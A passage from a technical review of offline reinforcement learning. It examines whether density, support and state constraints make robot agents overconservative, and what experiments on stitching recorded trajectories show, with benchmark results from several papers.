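- 100 different moves from position 3, recorded once each

With the density threshold at one eighth, or 100 moves out of 800, both directions pass at position 0, and the agent goes right because that move is rewarded. It goes right again at 1 and 2, where the record contains no other moves. At 3 it is stuck, because every available move has a density of 1/800 or less. Planning three moves ahead with the same check doesn't help, since all three moves from 0 to 3 pass. Kang and colleagues prove that a record with such a trap exists for every planning horizon.

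Their remedy is the Lyapunov density model, named after functions that control theorists use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point. It gives each state and action a number G, which starts at E(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and is therefore high where data are rare. The algorithm then repeats this update, called a backup:

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. After enough rounds, G is the highest value of E that the agent will have to accept after taking action a, if it chooses its later actions to keep E low.

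In the example, E is 2.1 for a move recorded 100 times and 6.7 for a move recorded once. The first round raises G to 6.7 for the step right from position 2, the second does the same for position 1, and the third for position 0. The step left from 0 keeps its value of 2.1, because it leads to −3, where the agent can stand still indefinitely. The planner then maximises predicted reward subject to

G(s, a) ≤ −log c

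When c is one eighth, the limit is 2.1, and only the step to the left satisfies it. If G is exact, an agent that follows this rule can stay above the density threshold forever, and any less restrictive rule would lose that guarantee.

The example also illustrates the objection to density constraints. Positions on this line change by simple addition, so a model that had learned to add would predict every move from position 3 correctly. The agent gives up reward to avoid a trap that exists only in the recorded data. Looking ahead makes the constraint stricter, since missing data three steps later now rules out a step that was recorded 100 times.

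### The hopper that stood still

Kang and colleagues tested the method on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to reach a target position. The training data contained about 8.5 million steps by noisy expert policies that hopped forwards, hopped backwards or stopped. They used this data to train a world model and a neural-network approximation of G. At every step, the planner sampled 1,024 actions, discarded those that broke the constraint, and took the remaining one with the best predicted result. If none passed, a backup policy trained to keep G low took over.

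The researchers set the threshold by the share of the recorded data that would fail it. At 0%, the robot fell over. At 50%, it hopped to its target. At 100%, it stood still, staying in familiar states but accomplishing nothing. Over the full range of thresholds, reward was low at both loose and strict settings, with many falls at the loose settings and few at the strict ones.

This is the clearest direct demonstration of overconservatism, because only the threshold changed. The strict setting ruled out hops that the planner completed at the intermediate setting, so the model must have predicted them well enough to act on. But this is an early result from a simple task, and it is weak evidence about rare situations because hopping was common in the record. The strict setting was also extreme, since the whole record failed its threshold. That left the planner almost nothing to choose from,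 and the robot was presumably following the backup policy most of the time.

Kang and colleagues compared the Lyapunov density model with three alternatives, using the same planner each time: no constraint, a check on the density of the current action alone, and a limit on the disagreement among five models. They tested each on the hopper, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds (different starting points for training). The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. Both simpler checks improved on it, and the Lyapunov density model did best on all three tasks, whether the comparison used each method's best threshold or its total score over all thresholds.

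Two design choices probably helped the constraint. The planner looked only one step ahead, which is when a constraint that accounts for later steps can help most. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also hand-labelled the points where an episode ended in failure as low-density, so G included some information about falls and crashes that did not come from the density estimate.

### One strictness for every state

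Many other methods limit how far the agent's policy π may diverge from the behaviour policy β, without looking at how common a state is. A typical objective is

J(π) − α D(π, β)

where J is the expected return, D is the divergence and α sets the strictness.

The √ε lemma of Mao, Qu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies to such limits. If the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, is at most √ε, then

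return of π ≤ return of β + 2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest one-step reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, while the last term is 20,000 √ε. The lemma restricts the agent only if √ε is below 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. With any looser limit, the bound exceeds the highest possible return, so how much return these methods actually lose has to be measured by experiment.

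In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) traced part of the loss in performance to using a single α for every state. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. An agent learning from recorded drivers should copy them closely at the light but choose the best of their behaviour when merging. A value of α strict enough for the light also forces the agent to imitate bad merging.

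One experiment used a maze with narrow corridors and wide rooms. The recorded behaviour was careful in the corridors, where a wrong step hits a wall, and aimless in the rooms. Two standard methods failed to reach the goal at any constraint strictness tested. With strict settings, the agents copied the aimless wandering and got stuck in the rooms, and with looser ones they ran into the corridor walls. A method that varied the strictness by state succeeded 80% of the time.

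The new method, ReDS, modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the two methods that failed. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the learned policy favours and raises the value of recorded actions, including bad ones. ReDS trains an additional policy to find actions that are common in the record but turn out badly, and lowers their values too. This approximates a support constraint, because the agent can concentrate on a good recorded action even if it is uncommon, while actions outside the record are still penalised.

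Singh and colleagues compared the two versions on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot looks for a goal in a maze. When the noise in the recorded behaviour varied strongly between regions, ReDS raised the score from 55 to 73 in a medium maze and from 42 to 53 in a large one. When the records instead had a systematic bias towards certain behaviours, which made them less uneven, ReDS scored 74 against the other version's 73 in the medium maze and 45 against 50 in the large one. These results come from three seeds.

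Tests on simulated robot arms that worked from camera images showed a similar pattern. ReDS raised success from 6.5% to 15.1% on a pick-and-place task where the recorded behaviour succeeded 4% of the time, and from 6.1% to 23.1% on a hard sorting task. On an easier sorting task with more even recorded data, the scores were nearly the same, at 31.4% and 31.2%.

The gains therefore appeared mainly where the record was uneven, as expected from the argument about α. These agents needed a looser rule in some states and a strict one in others. A looser rule alone was not enough, since two older methods that Singh and colleagues class as support constraints scored zero on all four maze records.

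### Going slightly beyond the recorded actions

To apply a support constraint, a developer has to estimate everything that the behaviour policy might have done. In *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University tried a simpler rule based on the distance between a new action and a recorded one. They start from how value errors spread in Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the algorithm can choose any action as the best, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and the error passes back to earlier states, but if it can choose only recorded actions, the agent can't improve on the record.

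Their method, DMG, mixes the two:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ [ λ × (best nearby value) + (1 − λ) × (best recorded value) ]

"Nearby" includes unrecorded actions close to recorded ones. The mixing multiplies errors in these actions' values by λγ at each step, whereas ordinary Q-learning multiplies them by γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.25, an error of 1 contributes about 0.015 after three steps, compared with 0.97 without the mixing. Mao, Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, training on a recorded action moves the estimated values of very similar actions in approximately the right direction.

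In November 2025 the same group published ANQ, the method of Mao, Qu and colleagues, which adjusts the permitted distance for each recorded action:

‖ã − a‖ ≤ ρ exp(−κ A(s, a))

Here ã is the new action, a is the recorded one, and ρ is the base radius. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better than usual the recorded action is in state s, and κ sets how strongly the radius depends on it. With κ = 1, an advantage of 1 shrinks the radius to 0.37ρ and an advantage of −1 stretches it to 2.7ρ, so the agent searches more widely around poor actions than good ones.

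Both papers report scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with 0 corresponding to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table gives average scores per task, calculated from the papers' totals over five seeds.

| Method | Rule for choosing actions | 15 locomotion tasks | 6 AntMaze tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | limited divergence from the behaviour policy | 67.3 | 36.3 |
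| IQL | recorded actions only | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| BEAR | support constraint | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| SPOT | support constraint | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| DMG | near recorded actions | 78.9 | 73.2 |
| ANQ | near recorded actions, adjustable distance | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The two methods that go slightly beyond the recorded data perform best in the table. However, the table compares whole algorithms that differ in many respects, and the results of the two support constraints differ widely. Mao, Qu and colleagues attribute the weakness of support constraints to the difficulty of modelling the behaviour policy. Their own method had its largest lead when they made good actions scarce by mixing random behaviour into expert data, or when they discarded much of the data.

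Experiments that vary a single setting are better evidence about strictness. Mao, Wang and colleagues varied how strongly DMG ties the policy to good recorded actions, and separately varied λ from 0 to 1. Moderate settings of each performed best. Loosening either one raised the value estimates, which diverged in some runs at high λ. ANQ's performance also rose and then fell as the permitted distance grew. The hopper's curve has the same shape, although these agents have no world model. Mao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DMG may still be too conservative when a network suits the task and generalises well to all actions.

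Both methods relax the rule only for actions in recorded states. An unfamiliar combination of familiar parts, such as the American driver on a British road, is usually a new state, and neither method trains the agent on new states.

### Dropping the penalty altogether

Ni and colleagues removed the uncertainty penalty completely. A calculation based on their two-armed bandit, described earlier, shows how much a penalised agent can lose by never trying the unrecorded arm. An episode has 100 pulls, and the recorded arm gives a reward half the time. Suppose ten pulls are enough to tell which arm is better. Trying the unrecorded arm then loses about three rewards if it gives a reward 20% of the time, but switching to it gains about 30 if it gives one 80% of the time.

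The two kinds of agent pursue different objectives:

Conservative: max over π of [ min over m of J(π, m) ]

Bayesian: max over π of [ average over m of J(π, m) ]

J(π, m) is the return that policy π would get if model m were correct, and m ranges over the models that fit the record. The conservative objective assigns the unseen arm the lowest reward the record allows, so trying it looks pointless. A Bayesian agent trains on many versions of the bandit, and the unseen arm gives a high reward in some of them, so a short test is worthwhile. To act on the result, the agent needs a memory of the episode so far.

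To apply the idea to robots, Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY, which trains 100 world models on the record. In each practice run, the agent starts from a recorded moment and acts inside one of these models, picked at random. The run ends when the 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the record.

This cut-off is close to what the overconservatism argument supports. It is based on disagreement between the models' predictions rather than on density, so a practice run can pass through an unrecorded state if the predictions agree there as closely as they do on recorded states. Reaching the cut-off brings no penalty and only stops the agent from practising on predictions that are probably wrong. Its weakness, as in the hidden-interaction example, is that the models' predictions can agree and still be wrong.

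Earlier methods usually kept imagined practice runs to a few steps to limit compounding error, but Ni and colleagues found that an agent without a penalty needs long ones. After H imagined steps, the algorithm adds γᴴ times its estimate of all later reward, which tends to be too high. Longer runs give this estimate less weight. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls from 0.95 after five steps to 0.13 after 200. Most tasks had episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and on nearly all of these the longest quarter of practice runs lasted at least 64 steps. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data reduced the average score from 80.1 to 22.5, because the value estimates became far too high. Ni and colleagues also limited how far a model could move the predicted state in a single step, to keep long predictions stable.

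NEUBAY produced the best average score to date on seven of 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. Conservative methods still had the higher average on all four groups of tasks:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit manipulation (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
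| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor, five of seven where it was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of situations, and three of 15 where it was of medium quality but covered a narrow range. The result for poor behaviour fits the bandit, in which caution hurts performance because the record contains no good action. Ni and colleagues suggest that NEUBAY does poorly with narrow records because its 100 models don't represent the remaining uncertainty well enough.

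They also put the penalty back into NEUBAY at several strengths and left everything else unchanged, which tests strictness more cleanly than comparing algorithms does. The last two rows omit tasks where the scores were zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
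| Adroit manipulation | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A heavy penalty lowered the average score everywhere, and a light one made almost no difference on D4RL locomotion. The comparison somewhat favors the agent without a penalty, since the researchers had tuned the other settings for it. Despite these averages, a penalty produced large gains on particular datasets, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one medium-quality hopper dataset. The best penalty strength varied by dataset.

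### Agents reach unfamiliar states anyway

Even when a rule restricts an agent's actions in recorded states, small differences from the recorded behaviour add up, and the agent drifts into situations for which it has no data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this matters.

Park and colleagues used six D4RL tasks for which they had expert policies. They measured how far each agent's actions were from the expert's on three sets of states: those in the training data, others held back from the same data, and those the agent reached when it ran. They then let the agents keep learning from new trials, with eight seeds per task. In many of the tasks, only the error on the states the agents reached fell, and the other two errors often stayed flat while performance improved. The error on the states the agents reached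 was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn nearly as good a policy as they can for familiar states, and that poor generalisation to unfamiliar ones is often the main bottleneck.

Defenders of density constraints can argue from this finding that if agents act badly in unfamiliar states, a constraint that accounts for where actions lead, such as the Lyapunov density model, should keep them out of those states. But the finding also shows that an agent can need competence in unfamiliar states even when a constraint governs its actions. We can't tell from it whether these agents could have had that competence, because they acted from policies, and a world model might have predicted those states better or worse than the policies handled them.

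One of the remedies that Park and colleagues tried gives a hint. They left the policy and the value function as they were and adjusted each action as the agent ran:

a ← a + η ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The adjustment moves the action a short distance, set by η, in the direction that raises its estimated value. It improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested without using new data, so the value function must have contained useful information that the policy did not capture. Some of the improvement may have come from familiar states, since the adjustment applies in every state.

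Another remedy was to collect broader data. Park and colleagues added noise to the actions of expert policies, which made the policies perform worse but visit more states. Agents trained on the noisier data generally did better. A developer who can collect such data can therefore keep a density constraint and make the agent less overconservative, because more of the useful states will satisfy the constraint.

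The same study compared two ways of deriving a policy from a value function. One copies recorded actions and gives the better ones more weight, so its actions stay within the recorded range. The other adjusts its actions towards higher estimated values, with a penalty for departing from the recorded ones, and can go slightly beyond that range. The second method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. With diverse but poor data for a simulated walker, it scored 191 and the first scored 99. Besides the extra freedom, Park and colleagues give other reasons for the gap, including that weighted copying can end up relying on a few highly rated examples and overfitting to them.

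### Rare states, tuning and the price of a fall

These experiments showed that constraints can be too strict, but few of them isolated rare states that the agent's model predicts well, which are the concern here. A D4RL score combines performance in those states with performance in common states and in rare states that the model predicts badly. When a looser rule raises the score, the gain could come from better use of ordinary recorded actions, as it probably did for the hopper. To isolate the rare states that the model predicts well, an experimenter would have to withhold certain combinations from the data, check the model's predictions for them, and then vary the threshold on a task that requires those combinations.

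The researchers also chose their settings using information that an offline agent lacks. Kang and colleagues compared methods at the thresholds that worked best in the simulator. Singh and colleagues ran the saved versions of each agent and picked the best one, and Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY on its final performance in the real task environment, which is common practice in the field. Some intermediate level of strictness evidently works well on these tasks, but a developer who can't test the agent before using it may be unable to find that level and may reasonably err on the strict side.

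Failures in simulation only reduce reward. When the hopper falls, the episode ends and the next one begins with an undamaged robot. A rule that makes nine runs slightly better and ruins the tenth can therefore still raise the average score. On one walker dataset, NEUBAY scored 106.4 against 95.5 for the best earlier method, but its standard deviation was 23.0 against 0.4. These deviations are across training runs, so a developer who trained and deployed a single agent could easily get a worse one with NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

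## Experiments on stitching recorded behaviour

An agent that copies whole trajectories from its record can do no better than the best of them. It can do better by stitching, or joining pieces of different trajectories into a route that isn't in the record. Whether a safety rule allows stitching depends on how it treats the places where trajectories meet, which few trajectories may pass through.

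### A bridge that few drivers use

Suppose a record holds 1,000 delivery trips of three moves each. Half go from a farm to a village, where the load earns 1, and half go from a quarry to a town, where the load earns 10. Nearly all the drivers stay on their group's main road, but ten in each group leave it at a junction and cross the same bridge. The farm drivers then turn towards the village and the quarry drivers towards the town. The agent starts at the farm. Its best route crosses the bridge and ends in the town, but no recorded driver took that whole route.

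The support constraint allows this route. At the junction, ten of the 500 farm drivers chose the bridge, so β = 0.02. At the bridge, ten of the 20 drivers chose the town, so β = 0.5. Both values are above zero, but an implementation that used a threshold of 5% instead of zero would block the turn to the bridge.

The record has 3,000 moves, of which 40 lead to or from the bridge. Each of these 40 has a density of 10/3,000, and every other move has a density of at least 490/3,000. A density threshold at the 5th percentile equals the density of the 150th move from the bottom, which is 490/3,000. The constraint therefore deletes exactly the 40 moves at the bridge, and the agent can no longer reach the town.

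A percentile threshold would still exclude the bridge if the record held a hundred times as many trips in the same proportions, because each move's density depends on its share of the record, which wouldn't change. But there would be 1,000 examples of each move at the bridge, probably enough for a world model to predict them well.

### Joining moves and copying trips

Q-learning finds the route to the town by working backwards. The better of the two moves from the bridge is worth 10, so the bridge is worth 10. That makes the farm drivers' turn to the bridge worth 10 too, compared with 1 for staying on the main road. The calculation treats each move separately, regardless of which trip it came from, so the quarry drivers' success raises the value of a turn that only farm drivers made.

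Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo methods instead average the rewards that whole trips went on to earn. All ten farm trips over the bridge earned 1, so a Monte Carlo average rates the bridge no higher than the main road.

Return-conditioned imitation has a similar difficulty. It trains a policy to copy the recorded action, given the state and the total reward the trip later earned. To use the policy, the developer specifies a high total. At the farm, that total is 10, which no recorded trip from the farm earned.

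Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use a three-state example to show that even unlimited data may not help. Trips from state s₀ begin with one of two actions, picked at random. One action leads to s₂, where these trips always make the wrong move and earn 0. Other trips start from s₁, make the right move at s₂ and earn 1. If the developer requests a return of 1 at s₀, no recorded trip matches. If the developer requests 0, the policy picks the useful first action half the time, but it makes the right move at s₂ only if the developer changes the request to 1 there. The usual procedure only subtracts the reward received so far, so the request stays at 0 and the policy earns nothing. A policy that also takes the trip's history into account fails even if the developer changes the request,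 because no recorded trip from s₀ made the right move at s₂.

Complete examples also become scarce as routes get longer. If a route needs three crossings and drivers independently take each one on 1 trip in 50, only 1 trip in 125,000 contains all three. A record of 125,000 trips would still contain about 2,500 examples of each crossing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of H steps on which return-conditioned imitation needs on the order of 10^(H/2) samples, or ten billion for 20 steps. A method that works move by move needs only enough examples of each move.

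Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested stitching in a simulated plane with a wall and a goal. In an easy version, some recorded runs went upwards from the agent's starting area, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, a return-conditioned policy that sees only the current state, did almost as well as the temporal-difference methods. It followed the usual behaviour until it reached the runs that led to the goal. Decision Transformer, which also sees the history, failed completely. The hard version added runs that went right from the starting area, and RvS failed too.

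TD3+BC, a temporal-difference method, also struggled in the hard version. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect both unstable training and the method's penalty for departing from recorded actions, because the added runs pulled the agent the wrong way. If the penalty was the cause, a constraint on actions prevented a stitch that the data made possible, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

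### New pairs of starts and goals

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that researchers use the word "stitching" for several abilities. It can mean picking out a short route that is rare in the record, improving on the behaviour policy over several rounds of learning, or connecting a start and a goal that never occur in the same trip, such as the farm and the town. Ghugare and colleagues study the last of these, which they call combinatorial generalisation. It resembles the compositional generalisation in premise 3, except that the new combination is a task, and the agent has to find a route instead of predicting an outcome.

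They prove that the gap can persist even with infinite data. A driver who copies the record one move at a time, forgetting where the trip began, would take the bridge in 2% of trips from the farm and then turn to the town half the time, so 1% of these trips would reach the town. No recorded trip from the farm reaches the town, however long the recording continues. An imitator that learns from start and goal pairs within single trips therefore has no guarantee of learning what to do when asked to go from the farm to the town.

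The mazes in D4RL, the benchmark collection used in several experiments above, are a poor test of this ability. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training data. They made new datasets by dividing each maze into regions that overlapped only slightly and sending a different policy through each region. They then tested agents on routes from one region to another.

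RvS and Decision Transformer, here given a goal instead of a total reward, did badly. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which later used the same datasets, reports that RvS succeeded in 17%, 1% and 3% of attempts in mazes of increasing size. Ghugare and colleagues gave Decision Transformer ten times as much data and, separately, more layers, but neither change helped much.

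Changing the goals in the training examples helped more. For example, when a farm driver turns towards the bridge, with the bridge as the goal, the method finds another trip that passed near the bridge and changes the goal to a later place on that trip, such as the town. The policy is then trained to turn towards the bridge when the goal is the town. Luo and colleagues report that two versions of this method, used with RvS, succeeded 76% and 97% of the time in the smallest maze, 21% and 55% in the middle one, and 31% and 38% in the largest. The method needs a way to tell which states are near each other. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, so two places on opposite sides of a wall can count as neighbours.

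A model can also succeed on a new state-goal pair by accident. Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times on a five-state task, and it solved the new pair in three runs. In those three, it had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal was. In the other seven, it had learned to go right from any state when the goal was state 4. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

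### Moving boxes into unseen arrangements

Temporal-difference learning can also fail to stitch. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on a board where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target cells. The agents learned online from their own experience, 500 million moves in all, but the researchers restricted the training tasks and then tested combinations that those tasks had left out.

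In one experiment, agents trained on moving all the boxes on a six-by-six board from one quarter to a neighbouring quarter. The test was to move the boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which an agent could do by joining two moves like those in training. With one box, a temporal-difference method called DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. DQN did worse as the researchers added boxes, and with four it never succeeded on the test.

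One possible reason is that training covers a smaller share of the possible arrangements as boxes are added. If the boxes in each training task stay within the two quarters that the task uses, training can cover all 36 positions of one box, but only 74% of the arrangements of two boxes, 41% of three, and 20% of the 58,905 arrangements of four. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw agents carry one box diagonally before the others had left the first quarter, producing an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

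This result gives some support to density constraints. A route through familiar arrangements was available, and a rule confining the agent to them would have prevented the early diagonal move. Bortkiewicz and colleagues themselves suggest keeping agents closer to their training observations. However, the agents acted from learned values and had no world model. A model that tracked each box separately might have easily predicted the unfamiliar arrangements, because boxes in different quarters barely affect one another.

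In their other main test, every arrangement of boxes could occur in training, so only the pairing of start and goal was new. Some boxes started on their targets in training, but none did in testing. Most of the Monte Carlo methods stitched in this test too. One did well at moving four boxes after training that required it to move only three.

Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice of method. Ghugare and colleagues found no such benefit from adding layers to Decision Transformer, but that system copies actions from a fixed record. The networks that Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested estimated values from experience that the agents kept collecting.

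### New actions that lead to known states

The bridge example assumes that someone has recorded every move the agent needs. Suppose instead that two bridges stand side by side. Farm drivers use one and quarry drivers use the other. Because nobody has driven the short stretch of road between them, a support constraint forbids it, even though both ends are in the record.

Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that allows it. Under the usual state-action constraint, Q-learning values a state s′ by the best action recorded there:

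V(s′) = max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with (s′, a′) in the record

Under their state constraint, the agent may take any action that leads to a recorded state:

V(s′) = max Q(s′, s″), over states s″ in the record that one action can reach from s′

Here Q(s′, s″) is the value of moving from s′ to s″. Hepburn and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the state constraint never gives a worse policy than the state-action constraint. If no unrecorded action connects two recorded states, the two constraints are identical. Each additional connection adds an option to a maximum, which can raise the value but can't lower it. The state constraint also needs less data to guarantee the best possible policy, because the record has to cover every state but not every action in every state.

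The theorem assumes that the agent knows which states it can reach. If it wrongly believes that it can drive between the bridges, this may lead to model exploitation. The theorem also assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, an untried action might lead to a recorded state 90% of the time and into the river the other 10%.

Hepburn and colleagues compared the state and state-action constraints in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The record held four trajectories that together covered 57 states. The agent could reach the goal from all 57 under the state constraint, but from only 11 under the state-action constraint, no more than it could by copying the record.

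The researchers supplied the list of reachable states by hand, counting any cell one step away as reachable. In effect, the agent had a perfect world model for moves between recorded cells, so the maze doesn't test whether a model can learn to predict untried actions.

For simulated robots, Hepburn and colleagues had to learn which states were reachable. One set of networks, I, guesses the action that would take the robot from state s to a recorded state ŝ, and another set, f, predicts the result of that action. The algorithm, StaCQ, treats ŝ as reachable if the prediction comes close enough:

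‖f(s, I(s, ŝ)) − ŝ‖ ≤ ε

They set ε so that the error in any part of the state was at most 10% of the range the robot could cover in one step.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, StaCQ averaged 90.4 points. BCQ, which stays close to the recorded actions, averaged 66.9, and IQL, which learns values from recorded actions only, averaged 77.0. On the six AntMaze datasets, where stitching matters more, StaCQ averaged 51.6, BCQ 19.0 and IQL 63.0. StaCQ's scores on three of the six had standard deviations of about 26 points between training runs. Hepburn and colleagues attribute IQL's lead to how it derives a policy from its values. The result also suggests that recorded actions alone may be enough to stitch paths through these mazes, as they are at the single bridge.

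### Long routes from short recordings

OGBench, a newer benchmark, has datasets designed for stitching. In its versions of AntMaze, the four-legged robot learns from trips that cover at most four blocks of a maze and must then make trips of up to 30. Several methods from 2025 do this far better than imitation.

Luo and colleagues' method, CompDiffuser, trains a diffusion model to generate short pieces of trajectory. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sample remains. To plan a long trip, it generates several overlapping pieces together, with the first fixed to the start and the last to the goal. At each step, it adjusts each piece to fit its neighbours, so the ends come to match. A separate network turns the plan into leg movements. CompDiffuser succeeded in every attempt on the region datasets where RvS had failed.

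*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents GAS, a method that plans on a map of states. GAS first learns to represent states so that the distance between two of them approximates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. To build the map, it groups nearby states from different trips into nodes and links nodes that are a short distance apart, including pairs that no single trip connected. A standard shortest-path algorithm then picks a series of intermediate goals, and a learned policy moves the robot from one to the next.

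The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in three AntMaze datasets. HIQL is an earlier method that learns to set intermediate goals.

| Method | Reported by | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned imitation | Luo and colleagues | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| HIQL | Luo and colleagues | 94 | 67 | 21 |
| CompDiffuser, planning position only | Luo and colleagues | 96 | 86 | 65 |
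| CompDiffuser, planning 29 quantities | Luo and colleagues | 97 | 66 | 28 |
| HIQL | Baek and colleagues | 92 | 72 | 1 |
| GAS | Baek and colleagues | 98 | 96 | 88 |
| GAS, from camera images | Baek and colleagues | 90 | 75 | 56 |

HIQL's result in the giant maze differs by 20 points between the two papers, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between imitation and the best methods is far too large to explain this way. Part of CompDiffuser's success comes from replanning when it strays from its plan. Without replanning, its success rate in the giant maze fell from 65% to 27%.

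CompDiffuser's two rows show how much stitching depends on the description of a state. The more successful version plans only the robot's location in the maze, and trips often cross in two dimensions. The other version also plans the positions and speeds of the joints, 29 quantities in all, and two trips will almost never match in all of them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the longer description is also harder to model. A density constraint has the same problem, because a place that many trips crossed can count as unfamiliar if the robot's legs are in a new position. Treating location separately, as a factored model would, avoids this, but the researchers chose the two coordinates themselves.

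GAS plans well even after discarding most of the recorded states. It keeps those where the robot was making efficient progress, which were 8% of the total in the giant maze. It scored 88.3 with this filter and 75.3 with all the states. The policy that moves the robot between intermediate goals still learned from the full record. An agent can therefore benefit from planning with fewer states if the filter removes wasteful behaviour. A density threshold could do the opposite, keeping frequent aimless wandering and deleting an efficient crossing that few trips used.

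Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues keep imitation but change how the network represents states. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), they train the network to predict, from the current state, its own representation of a state a random number of steps later. States that tend to follow one another then get similar representations. In the delivery example, the town's representation would resemble the bridge's, so a policy asked for the town might head for the bridge. Lawson and colleagues report that imitation with this addition outperformed, on average, the other methods they compared on OGBench.

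### Which constraints the evidence counts against

An agent that stitches can do much better than the behaviour policy, so a rule that restricts it to whole recorded trips, or to the most common action in each state, can make it perform much worse. This doesn't mean the agent needs to enter unfamiliar states. The following table applies three rules to the delivery agent and adds a third possible route, across a field where nobody has driven.

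| Rule | Bridge that both groups used | Undriven road between two bridges | Field that nobody has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density threshold at the 5th percentile | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Support constraint | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| State constraint | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Most of the successes above correspond to the first two routes. GAS builds its map from averages of nearby recorded states, and CompDiffuser assembles pieces that resemble recorded ones. An agent under the state constraint, which forbids unrecorded states, still solved all of Hepburn and colleagues' maze. Someone who wants to keep agents out of unseen states can accept nearly all of this evidence. They only need to answer the experiments on states absent from the data, which the next section covers.

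The evidence on rare crossings is weaker than the bridge example might suggest. None of these groups applied a density threshold to a stitching task, and the crossings in their mazes are not especially rare. Ghugare and colleagues' regions overlap in a small area, but two policies visit it, so it may hold more data than its surroundings. A moderate threshold might still allow those crossings.

Rare crossings may matter more in ordinary records, though. Where drivers choose freely at each junction, drivers at a busy crossing will soon cover every combination of start and destination by chance, so the agent can copy a complete trip. The crossings that still require stitching will tend to be those few drivers used. A developer could keep some of these available to the agent by basing the threshold on the number of examples instead of their share of the record. The agent could then use the bridge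 once enough drivers had crossed it, but would still be kept off the field.

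## Experiments that train agents on recombined experience

Suppose a dataset contains many runs in which a robot sweeps one of two boxes to the side of a table, but none in which it sweeps both. If the task is to sweep both, the finished state is missing from the data, so a robot confined to recorded states can't finish. Several groups have trained agents for tasks like this on artificial experience made by recombining parts of the real data.

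### How MoCoDA produces new experience

Pitis and colleagues built a method called MoCoDA on their theorem that factored models generalise to unseen combinations. It has three steps:

1. Sample new combinations of state and action in which each mechanism receives inputs that the record covers well.
2. Predict what follows each combination, using a learned factored model.
3. Train an offline reinforcement learning agent on the predictions, together with the real record if desired.

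In the sweeping task, as long as the boxes are apart, a box's next position depends on the hook that the robot holds, the robot's action and the box's own position. Let h be the state of the hook, a the action, and b₁ and b₂ the states of the boxes. The first step then draws samples from

P(h, a) × P(b₁ | h, a) × P(b₂ | h, a)

and estimates all three probabilities from the record. Suppose that when the hook is at the far side of the table, box 1 is there with it half the time and box 2 the other half. The two boxes are never there together. But the sampler picks their positions separately, so both boxes are at the far side in a quarter of its samples with the hook there. The model has many examples of what the hook does to either box in that position.

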